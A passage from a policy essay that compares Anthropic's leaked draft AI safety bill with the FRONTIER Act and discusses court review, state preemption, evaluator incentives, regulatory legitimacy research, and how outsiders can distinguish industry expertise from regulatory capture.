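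Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay on sale until the Commerce Department had persuaded a judge, who could then suspend sales for an initial 45 days. A developer would therefore lose very little from a mistaken warning, compared with up to several weeks of sales under the FRONTIER Act. But if the warning was right, the public would bear the risk of the delay.

### What the critics objected to

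Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies AI law, predicting that without licences, evaluators would compete to sell the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A ban on tying evaluators' pay to audit results doesn't solve this, because a developer who dislikes a strict evaluator can hire another one next time.

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, welcomes competition between evaluators but wants the government to license them. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. That risk would have to supply nearly all of an evaluator's incentive to be strict, because the same bill protects evaluators from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe.

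Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had worked on SB 1047, objected to the draft's instructions for the judge. The draft tells the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but not how the public could be harmed if the model stays available. A judge could still weigh that harm, but only the developer's lawyers would have a sentence of the statute to quote on this point. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a model than it is under existing law, because it would close off state action.

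Hashim's own objection is that the bill could not adapt. Commerce would never be able to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and states could no longer fill the gap. He points out that Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had recently said AI might be fully able to improve itself by 2027. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding state rules should at least create a federal regime that can evolve. This seems the hardest objection to answer, because Anthropic itself has argued since 2024 that detailed technical rules go out of date quickly.

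Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He says courts can weigh harms against benefits for ordinary dangers, but some mistakes with advanced AI would be permanent. He also says the evaluator, chosen by the developer, would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Hashim quotes his harshest conclusion, that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

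Hashim granted that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some places. He praised its provisions on companies' security and said it addressed failures to contain a model and the risks of AI that automates AI research. The FRONTIER Act covers security mainly by requiring each large developer to describe its own protections in its safety framework. Anthropic's lower computing threshold is another improvement because it would cover models that the FRONTIER Act would miss, which matters more as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

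### Weak points in the FRONTIER Act

The critics used the FRONTIER Act as their benchmark, but safety advocates also had complaints about it. The advocacy group ARI titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (ARI, 2026).

The bill lets Commerce raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. Anthropic had asked for a similar one-way power in California in 2024. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, Commerce could not bring those models under the law.

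Mowshowitz's objection about weighing harms against benefits also applies to the bill's safety test. An evaluator must judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model would pass if its expected benefits were $2 billion. Many people would refuse that gamble, but the bill gives them no grounds to object.

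The preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft's, but it has no end date, whereas the June clause would have expired after three years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, it targets closely related state laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Although states could no longer write such rules themselves, their attorneys general could still choose to receive companies' reports and sue over violations of the federal law.

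### Anthropic's defence

Cimino, who had described the draft as a translation of the June framework, said it left out some of the company's ideas partly because they were so new. These included Amodei's proposals for slowing the pace of AI development, which staff were still trying to turn into policy.

Amodei writes that the text was meant to be one piece of a law that many legislators would assemble, not a complete package, a first draft or even the opening of a negotiation. He says he approved the work to show that Anthropic was serious about the framework and not just posing in public. He takes responsibility for making the language look like a whole bill and for the overbroad preemption clause. He says he did not read the text because it was not a major effort to pass a law, and that for such an effort he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

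The empty sections and bracketed titles support the claim that the draft was unfinished, but it had definitions, a regulator, a court procedure and a preemption clause, which are the parts legislators bargain over. The spokesperson's first statement also urged Congress to act on the draft's policies. An aide who received it in early October would have had no obvious reason to treat it as a fragment.

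Amodei's defence also leaves a problem with the preemption clause. If the draft contained only some of the duties that Anthropic wanted in federal law, it should have displaced only the state laws that covered those duties. Instead it preempted state law broadly, and an office that used the language as it stood would have copied the broad preemption along with the incomplete set of duties.

Cimino defended the principle of preemption. He wrote that federal law already overrides state law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, and that Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard. He noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. The draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers, kept liability under state common law, and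 resolved ambiguities in the states' favour. Cimino promised to make clear that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

Mowshowitz thought this reply was better than defending the text, but he denied that the draft amounted to a very strong standard. His argument is stronger, because the draft gave Commerce no power to write standards.

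Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the harm threshold from California law but that it was probably time to revisit it. He also accepted that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Hashim saw some hope in these replies.

By December the company's position had changed. Amodei now says that Anthropic will support mandatory testing and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, a waiting period to slow AI systems' self-improvement, and delays or blocks on safety grounds. He wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, which is close to the opposite of the draft's preemption clause. He isn't sure Anthropic will write legislative language again, and suggests that an informal framework might be a better way to work with members of Congress.

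### The June export-control order

Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration had in effect created a licensing system, although the president's executive order that month disclaimed one.

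Hashim thinks this explains the draft, which he describes as a company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it. Mowshowitz draws a different lesson from the same episode. The government can already take a model down, so he would replace the improvised method with a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court. He believes the June order did lasting damage to relations with allies and to confidence in American technology.

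It is unclear whether the draft would have prevented another order like this one. Stanciuc reports that it would have barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Cimino wrote that it left export controls and the government's other national security powers in place. If he is right, the draft would not have limited the power that Commerce used against Anthropic, which would weaken Hashim's explanation.

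The FRONTIER Act might protect a developer better on this point. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. An administration could probably avoid this limit by citing another reason, such as trade policy.

Still, the reasons for wanting limits are not only commercial. Some officials were already hostile to Anthropic, and the power to switch off its main product would give them a way to punish it. Anyone who wants a strong regulator has to consider who might run it.

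### Would courts make a regulator stricter?

In December Amodei used court review as an example of a proposal that can look self-serving without being so. He writes that an agency is often stricter in practice if it has to justify its decisions, for example to a court. A law that gives an agency open-ended power to block releases sounds strict, but in his view the agency may become careless about what it approves, because nobody forces it to follow a rigorous procedure. His post gives no examples, but the records of other American regulators bear on the claim.

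Some of it supports him. In 1981 the federal road safety agency cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons. The agency issued a new requirement the following year. Lawsuits also made the EPA write air-toxics rules that it would otherwise have delayed.

In both cases, though, outsiders went to court because an agency had done too little. According to published accounts of Anthropic's draft, a court would be involved only when Commerce wanted to block a model. If Commerce ignored an evaluator's warning, it would not have to explain itself to anybody. Officials would have a reason to do nothing, because they would have to prove their case only when they acted. The FRONTIER Act also gives outsiders no right to challenge inaction, but it makes action easier.

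Court review has usually slowed regulators down when companies brought the challenge. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to one. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 because the agency had not shown that the old one posed a significant risk. OSHA set the same limit again in 1987. Having to justify it had produced much fuller evidence but delayed workers' protection by seven years.

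The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989 after about ten years of work, but in 1991 an appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that it chose the least burdensome option. The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that part of the law until after Congress rewrote it in 2016, in the chemicals act that Senators Vitter and Udall sponsored. More recently, courts blocked the FDA's picture warnings on cigarettes and overturned its refusals of flavoured vaping products.

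These cases concern permanent rules and product decisions, whereas the draft's court would deal with emergencies. Cimino compared the draft's procedure to the one OSHA follows for imminent dangers at work. When an inspector finds such a danger and the employer won't fix it, the agency has to ask a federal court for an order. As Mowshowitz points out, the judge can act before hearing the employer, though such an order lasts at most five days.

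A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order people out of the area at once, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. Mine inspectors use this power routinely, while OSHA seldom goes to court over an imminent danger. The comparison is imperfect because mines are more dangerous than most workplaces and inspectors visit them more often, and because the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make most employers comply.

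A comparison within the mine safety agency avoids most of these difficulties. Since 1977 the agency has also been able to ask a court for an injunction against a mine with a pattern of violations. It first did so in 2010, but its inspectors had been issuing their own emergency orders throughout that time.

Amodei's argument is therefore strongest when an agency has time to prepare its decision, and when both the companies it regulates and the people harmed by its inaction can sue. It is a weak defence of requiring a judge's approval before an emergency order. A law could get some of the rigour he wants by letting Commerce act first and defend the order in court within days, and by requiring it to explain in writing any refusal to act on an evaluator's warning.

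### The charge that such rules entrench large firms

Safety advocates called the draft too weak, while opponents of AI regulation have long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to preempt this objection. One of them, Scott Franklin, said the bill covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models, not start-ups.

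The bill's thresholds support his claim. It would require developers to keep an outside evaluator only if they have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, a group that presumably includes Anthropic. A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue would be exempt.

Under Anthropic's draft, that developer might not. The draft applies from a tenth of the computing power, uses a revenue test of $500 million and requires an evaluation every 180 days. The lower thresholds make the draft safer in one respect, but they also make it harder on Anthropic's mid-sized competitors, because evaluations are largely a fixed cost.

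The size of this advantage depends partly on the supply of evaluators. If only a few organisations can test advanced models, the largest developers can book them first and smaller ones may have to wait. The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage by delaying the duty until a year after Commerce licenses an evaluator with spare capacity. It also provides for a yearly report on the market by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

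Preemption, by contrast, helps small firms. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing the listed duties on any AI developer, even one too small to be covered by the federal duties. Neither level of government would then require such a company to disclose catastrophic risks, which is good for competition but may be bad for safety.

The choice between a court and an official may also affect competition. A developer with a large legal budget is better placed to fight Commerce before a judge who owes it no deference, while a developer with allies in the administration has the advantage if an official decides. Anthropic had few such allies in June 2026.

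## What company drafting does to the legitimacy of a rule

The dispute over Anthropic's draft was mostly about whether it would work as a law. A law also needs acceptance from the companies that have to obey it and the people it should protect, and either group may care who wrote it. A company's help with drafting can raise a rule's output legitimacy but lower its input legitimacy. How much the public minds may depend on how open and fair the drafting was (its throughput legitimacy).

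### Effects on the rule, the regulator and the firm

Legislators took Anthropic's advice on when developers should specify their tests and amended SB 1047, California's failed AI safety bill. The amendment made the bill easier to obey without much weakening it, but it also meant that Anthropic got a hearing few other Californians could have had.

People can judge who took part in making a rule as soon as they hear about it, but its results take years to appear. If the rule is meant to prevent rare disasters, people may never learn much from its results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year and that a good law halves it. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90 per cent without the law and 95 per cent with it. The public would learn almost nothing from ten such years about whether the law had worked or whether a company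 had weakened it. Such a law can't gain much acceptance through visible results, so its acceptance depends more on who took part and how than it does for most laws.

When a rule fails visibly, the regulator usually takes the blame, whoever suggested the wording. In the early 1970s the US road safety agency wanted airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Ford preferred a cheaper device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts, and its executives complained about the airbag plan to President Nixon in a private meeting in 1971. The agency accepted the device as an alternative, and most 1974 models had it. Drivers hated the device Ford had promoted, and in October 1974 Congress limited the agency's authority by forbidding it to require the device and giving itself a veto over future rules on automatic restraints.

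A firm's standing can change independently of the regulator's. Philip Morris's polls suggested that asking for regulation improved its standing, while Anthropic lost some goodwill when its own bill leaked. Philip Morris had model bills too, but the people it polled in 2001 didn't know about them.

Any benefit a firm gets from helping write its own rules lasts only while people trust the regulator. If they come to believe that the firm wrote the rules, the regulator's approval no longer reassures them. A safety-focused firm that sells its products partly on trust therefore has a selfish reason to want a regulator that can overrule it.

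### What survey experiments have found

Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, tested how people judge a rule when they know whom the regulator consulted. They showed 2,138 Belgian citizens, and 219 leaders of companies in food, packaging, retail and hospitality, a newspaper article about an invented European rule requiring organic packaging for all food. Each person read one of five versions, assigned at random, that differed only in whom the agency had consulted, then answered three questions about the process and three about the decision. The table gives the average acceptance of the process on a scale from 0 to 1.

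| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Anyone who wished to comment | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| A committee of both | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Citizens thought no better of a process that consulted only business than of one that consulted nobody. Company leaders also gave the mixed committee the highest score, though its lead over the business committee could be due to chance. The effects are real but modest, with the differences between the five versions explaining about 7 per cent of the variation in citizens' answers.

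The process made no measurable difference to how people judged the rule. Beyers and Arras found that right-leaning citizens, who liked the rule less, accepted it much more readily if they approved of the process. They conclude that a fair process can win over people who dislike regulation. The experiment can't establish this, because it randomly assigned which process people read about, but not whether they approved of it. Among all citizens, a rise in approval of the process went with a rise about half as large in acceptance of the rule. If approval had caused acceptance, the mixed committee, which raised approval by 0.17, should have raised acceptance by about 0.09. The survey was large enough to detect an increase of that size, but acceptance didn't rise. More likely, people who liked the rule also spoke well of the process.

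Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, ran a larger experiment with about 9,400 people in Britain, the United States and Germany. Each person judged two invented decisions, one on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and one on limits on sugar in drinks. The descriptions randomly varied whether legislators had invited equal numbers of business groups and *cause groups* (here environmental or consumer organisations) to a hearing, more of one than the other, or neither. They also varied which groups got the decision they wanted and what most of the public thought.

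Respondents rated how fair and democratic the process was on a five-point scale. Compared with inviting equal numbers of business and cause groups, inviting neither lowered the rating by 0.95 points, inviting more business groups by 0.49, and inviting more cause groups by 0.33. Unlike in Belgium, a hearing dominated by business was rated much higher than no hearing, probably because some cause groups still attended, while the Belgian committee had excluded them completely.

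Giving the under-represented side what it wanted did not repair the damage. The study estimated that when business dominated the hearing and the decision pleased only the cause groups, the score was about 0.53 points below the best case, in which both sides attended equally and both got their way. When the decision pleased only business, the score was about 0.85 points below. A company that writes a good bill in private therefore can't count on the bill's contents to make up for the process.

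Respondents' beliefs about business explained much of this. People who thought business groups were no richer and no less representative than cause groups judged both kinds of imbalance about equally harshly. A safety-focused firm might escape part of the penalty if the public thinks it represents more than its shareholders, although the experiment included no such firm. Campaigners may be the hardest to persuade. Rasmussen and Reher (2024), in *Public opinion towards Interest groups*, found that citizens with ties to cause groups are especially sensitive to how well the process represents those groups.

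These experiments are only indirect evidence about drafting. Respondents read about companies that attended hearings or sat on committees, but never that a company had written the text. They also didn't learn how well the rule had worked, so the experiments can't show whether good results would make up for a poor process. The experiments involved no real company with a reputation, and no opponents arguing against it for months. Respondents' answers also had no consequences for them, so they don't show whether people would obey the rule or vote against its author.

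An experiment also gives people information they would seldom have otherwise. In a trial run, Beyers and Arras gave some people an article that didn't mention consultation, and many complained that they couldn't answer questions about it. The researchers then told that group that the agency had consulted nobody. Outside an experiment, most people read articles that don't mention consultation, if they read about the rule at all.

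Recent opinion polls on AI have the same gap. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026 in which 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. Neither question is about the companies' role in writing rules. Someone who distrusts the companies might want them excluded from drafting, or might accept their help if the rules were strict enough to bind them.

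### When secrecy costs more than participation

Openness doesn't always make people accept a decision. Beyers and Arras review earlier experiments in which telling people in detail how officials had reached a decision made no difference, or sometimes made the decision seem less legitimate. Explaining the reasons for a policy worked better.

Secrecy is risky mainly because it may fail. Suppose that drafting a rule openly lowers a firm's public approval by 10 points, while drafting it secretly lowers approval by 40 points, but only if somebody finds out. Secrecy is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below one in four. The chance is probably higher than that for a bill that circulates among congressional offices. The chemical industry's file in 2015 and Anthropic's draft in 2026 both reached journalists within weeks or months.

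Secrecy probably did more harm than industry participation in the case of the 2015 chemicals bill. Environmental groups had also taken part in the negotiations, but the public learned only that the industry's name was in the file's properties. If Senator Udall's office had published each set of suggested edits with its author's name, the American Chemistry Council would have appeared as one contributor among many. Secrecy probably mattered less with Anthropic's draft, because critics objected mainly to its content and would have done so even if the company had published it.

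Secrecy can also make the rule worse. Opponents can't point out a loose definition they haven't seen, and by the time they see it, legislators may have traded other things for it. Still, negotiators have a fair reason to talk privately, since a group's members may revolt if it offers a concession in public before getting anything in return.

### Negotiated rulemaking

An agency can let both a company and its opponents help write a rule. In *negotiated rulemaking*, a US agency forms a committee of people the rule would affect, who try to agree on a text before the agency proposes one. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes the goal as a draft that all of them can accept. Under a 1990 law, the agency must announce the committee, let anyone the rule would significantly affect apply for a seat, and hold the committee's meetings in public. The agency then puts the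 draft through the usual comment process, and courts review the final rule as strictly as any other.

Agencies have seldom used the method. Between 1983 and 1996 they completed 35 negotiated rules, fewer than one in a thousand of their final rules. The quickest, on drawbridges over the Chicago River, took six months. The slowest, on protecting farm workers from pesticides, took nearly seven years, and one party walked out of the negotiations.

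Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits, but Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, found little sign of either. The EPA's negotiated rules took an average of 2.8 years, compared with 3.0 years for a group of its other substantial rules. Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules in court, or 50 per cent. The rate was 26 per cent for EPA rules in general and 35 per cent for major ones.

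*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) describes the reply to Coglianese by Philip Harter, an early advocate of negotiated rulemaking. Harter argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted a negotiation that the agency abandoned. By Harter's count, negotiation cut the time by about 32 per cent. He also said that none of the negotiated rules challenged in court matched what the committee had agreed, so the lawsuits may reflect the EPA's departures from the agreement. Coglianese answered him at length in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001).

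Coglianese's figures are good evidence against the promise that negotiation prevents lawsuits, but weak evidence that it causes them, because the sample is so small. If negotiated rules faced the same 35 per cent risk of a lawsuit as other major rules, six or more of 12 would end up in court by chance about one time in five.

Freeman and Langbein think speed and lawsuits matter less than whether people accept the rule. They rely on Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin's interviews with more than 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations, and with participants in six comparable rules that the agency wrote in the ordinary way. Participants rated the negotiations 2.1 on average, on a scale from −5 to +5. They reported learning more than participants in the ordinary process, and were more satisfied with the rule even after the researchers allowed for how much it benefited them. Industry didn't seem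 to have more influence in the negotiations than in ordinary rulemaking.

Participants had equal seats in the negotiations but unequal resources. Big businesses spent an average of $432,000 on research for a negotiation, while state governments spent $2,260 and environmental groups were also among the lowest spenders. Among environmental participants, 41 per cent thought they had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8 per cent of general business participants. The same gap appeared in ordinary rulemaking, so negotiation neither created nor closed it.

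Much of the bargaining happened outside the public meetings. More than nine in ten participants said that at least some results of informal talks ended up in the rule, and fewer than one in ten objected to such talks. People seem to tolerate private bargaining when their own side can take part.

The study defines legitimacy as how acceptable a rule is to those who helped develop it. That definition is useful for predicting whether companies will cooperate, but it doesn't cover the views of everyone else, which always includes most of the public.

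### The EU code of practice

The European Union instead had independent experts lead the drafting. Its AI Act of 2024 puts binding duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed 13 experts to chair the drafting of the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and copyright holders took part. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline.

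Companies that make AI models still had better access than everyone else, because they attended separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission had announced this in advance, explaining that these companies would have to apply the code, and it promised to share the minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that other participants had to rely mostly on written comments and large online meetings. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the third draft made it optional for companies to assess some risks to fundamental rights.

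Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, saying it went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. Groups representing authors and publishers rejected the copyright chapter as too weak. Complaints that the code is too strict and too weak don't prove that it is balanced, since each side gains by complaining whatever the text contains.

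Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the code, while other companies have to do so in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta could therefore reject the code without escaping the law. A company that helps shape such a code also gains less leverage by threatening to walk away, because it would still have the same duties.

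The arrangement resembles delegation to an intermediary, which Dessein found useful in some cases. It works only if the chairs know enough to question what companies tell them, and several of the chairs had spent their careers on AI.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a closed-door lunch. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted the accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, cites an unnamed source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact at that dinner, only a week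 before the signing. The evidence about authorship is thin, but if it is right, a safety-focused firm signed a text written by a competitor known for opposing stricter rules.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should assess it, and a committee of independent board members should oversee the whole arrangement. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, though its text allows that laws might eventually follow.

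On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines to their commitments. By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House calls them "minimum internal standards", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Because the standards are "internal", the companies will write them, and the published commitments give no outside body the power to reject them. The auditors will then presumably check each company against standards that it chose.

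Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the accord a formal version of industry self-regulation. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Congress later puts the accord into law, the most convenient text to copy will be the January standards, which the companies will have written without a comment period. If Congress does nothing, the accord will have worked like the voluntary codes that tobacco companies offered in place of regulation.

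The accord does have some value. It commits six rivals to outside audits, which California's law doesn't require, and it took days to write at a time when a federal statute was not close to passing. Because the promise is published, journalists and shareholders can also check the firms' conduct against it.

### How the three procedures compare

| | Negotiated rulemaking | EU code | White House accord |
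|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | A committee of affected parties, including the agency | Independent experts | Reportedly Zuckerberg; each company writes its own standards |
| Typical time | 2.8 years at the EPA | About nine months | About a week |
| Openness | Public notice and meetings, then public comment | Published drafts, with separate workshops for model makers | Private talks; the text came out after signing |
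| Balance | Business and its critics both have seats, but unequal money | Wide participation, with extra access for companies | Companies and the administration only |
| Enforceability | A binding regulation, open to court review | Voluntary to sign, but tied to binding duties and fines | No legal force |
| Acceptance | Participants liked it; half of the EPA's rules drew lawsuits | Most leading Western developers signed; Meta refused, and copyright groups objected | Six companies signed; public acceptance unknown |

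Companies accept a text most readily when it can't be enforced, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of legitimacy. Six companies could sign the accord at once because it exposed them to little risk. Meta, which reportedly wrote the accord, had refused to sign the European code the year before.

The two slower procedures also let critics object to a draft before it was final. Under the accord, critics would get that chance in January 2027, but only if the companies publish their standards in draft, which the reported commitments don't require. The accord's best defence is its speed, since AI systems changed a good deal during the nine months Europe spent on its code. But a regulator could adopt a short voluntary text quickly and still invite comments on the standards that follow.

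### What excluding companies costs

Survey experiments don't support the view, implied by some critics of company drafting, that a rule would be more legitimate without any company involvement. Belgian citizens rated the process of a mixed committee at 0.51 and that of a committee of citizen groups alone at 0.42. Respondents in Britain, the United States and Germany also rated a hearing lower when cause groups dominated it, though the drop was larger when business did. Company leaders, who have to carry out the rule, thought a committee without business was hardly better than no consultation.

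The stronger objection is that rules written without the necessary knowledge fail, and failure also reduces legitimacy. After recalls of toys containing lead, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in 2008, by 424 votes to one in the House and 89 to three in the Senate, so it had strong democratic credentials. The Act set strict lead limits for products for children aged 12 and under and required independent laboratories to test them. The Act turned out to cover children's bicycles, small motorcycles and old library books. Home workshops that made wooden toys faced test fees higher than their sales. The regulator repeatedly postponed parts of the law, and in 2011 Congress exempted ordinary books and off-road vehicles and relaxed the testing rules for very small producers.

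Someone who knew these trades could have predicted most of the trouble, yet companies had taken part in the debate. The large toy makers had supported federal testing rules, and the Act let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if it could prove the laboratory was independent. Mattel, whose recalled toys had helped prompt the law, won approval for several of its laboratories in 2009, while small competitors still had to pay outside laboratories.

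Legislators therefore need companies' knowledge, but hearing from only one company, or only the largest few, can leave the same gaps in a law as hearing from none. Librarians could have warned Congress about library books, and toymakers who made a few hundred toys a year could have warned it about wooden toys.

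## How outsiders can tell help from capture

Legislators need what companies know, so a company's part in writing a bill doesn't show whether the bill is good. Outsiders have to judge the text, usually in a hurry and without seeing how the company arrived at it. Carpenter and Moss define capture as a deliberate shift of regulation away from the public interest, and they specify what would prove it.

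### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss ask for three things, and call the combination the "gold standard" for a diagnosis of capture.

1. A defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one specific enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action by the industry that aimed at the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

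A firm's motive to capture its regulator does not prove that it has done so. If neighbours hear a father and son arguing bitterly a few days before the father is murdered, the argument is a reason to investigate the son but not enough to convict him.

Few cases meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. They think the closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a former US agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. In 1975 a Justice Department official told the Senate that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they oversaw. Even so, Carpenter and Moss find that proof of what the airlines themselves did is hard to find. Wallach, reviewing their book, reads this as an admission that probably no case meets the standard without controversy. Carpenter and Moss accept that the standard will miss some real capture, because they think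 false diagnoses are far more common.

That tradeoff makes sense for historians, who can wait for the archives to open. Each part of the proof is harder to establish while a bill is still before the legislature.

People disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests avoiding such disputes by using the statutes Congress has passed as the measure and asking whether industry has pulled an agency away from them. This could work for an agency that carries out an existing law, but it can't work for a new bill, because the company is helping to write the statute that would serve as the measure.

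To show that a company shifted a policy, a critic has to know what the policy would have been without the company, which the legal scholar Engstrom (2013) calls a "difficult counterfactual". Amodei and his critics disagree about this counterfactual for California's SB 1047. He thinks the bill was certain to fail without Anthropic's amendments, while they think it would have become a stronger law. An industry may also get what it wanted through ordinary representation, or because its interest really overlaps with the public's, as Carpenter and Moss's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) mentions. Their definition of capture requires regulation to move "consistently or repeatedly", so a single bill is not enough to meet it.

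Most evidence of intent is in company files, and few companies have to disclose them as Philip Morris did. Even full access might not settle what a company intended. If Anthropic's team exceeded its task in writing the 2026 draft, as Amodei says, it isn't obvious whose intention would count as the company's.

Legislators will therefore almost never have proof of capture before they vote, but suspicion far too weak to justify accusing a firm can be enough to justify changing its wording. A jury demands strong evidence because a conviction punishes someone. Rewriting a doubtful clause is not a punishment, and if the company was sincere, the result is at worst a slightly poorer clause.

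### What public support proves

A company's public support for regulation, which many people look at first, may not match its lobbying. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later, his company was lobbying against a safety provision that the institute considers minor. Wei and colleagues note that many AI companies that back regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

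A company's public support for regulation is weak evidence that its draft rules would help the public, as an invented example shows. Suppose companies have written 1,000 drafts, of which 500 would help the public and 500 are attempts at capture. Companies publicly support regulation in 80 per cent of the helpful cases and 60 per cent of the capture cases, so 400 helpful drafts and 300 capture drafts come from supportive companies. Someone who learns only that a company supports regulation should raise the chance that its draft is helpful from 50 per cent to 400 out of 700, or about 57 per cent.

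Now suppose the same person reads the draft and checks its clauses, for example to see whether a regulator could tighten the rule later. If 70 per cent of the helpful drafts and 20 per cent of the capture drafts pass, 280 helpful drafts and 60 capture drafts remain, so a draft that passes has an 82 per cent chance of being helpful. A draft that fails has only a one in three chance, even though the company supports regulation.

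The result depends on how many of the drafts were helpful to begin with. If only 200 of the 1,000 were, a draft that passed both checks would have a 54 per cent chance of being helpful. An optimist and a sceptic can therefore read the same bill with equal care and still disagree about the company.

Companies will also learn which clauses legislators look for. If half the capture drafts passed the test, instead of a fifth, passing would raise the chance that a draft is help rather than capture to only 65 per cent. But a company that adds a real power to tighten the rule, purely to look good, has still improved the rule, whereas an insincere speech in favour of regulation doesn't protect anyone.

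The example sorts drafts into two kinds, but real drafts are often both. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models an industry that can spend money simply to pull officials towards its view, or can do so in a way that also gives them useful information. In the model, the chance to influence officials can lead the industry to produce more information, so making officials immune to influence is not generally the best policy. Good technical advice in a company's draft is therefore no evidence that the rest of the draft is harmless. It makes more sense to judge a draft clause by clause than as a whole.

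### Tests of the text

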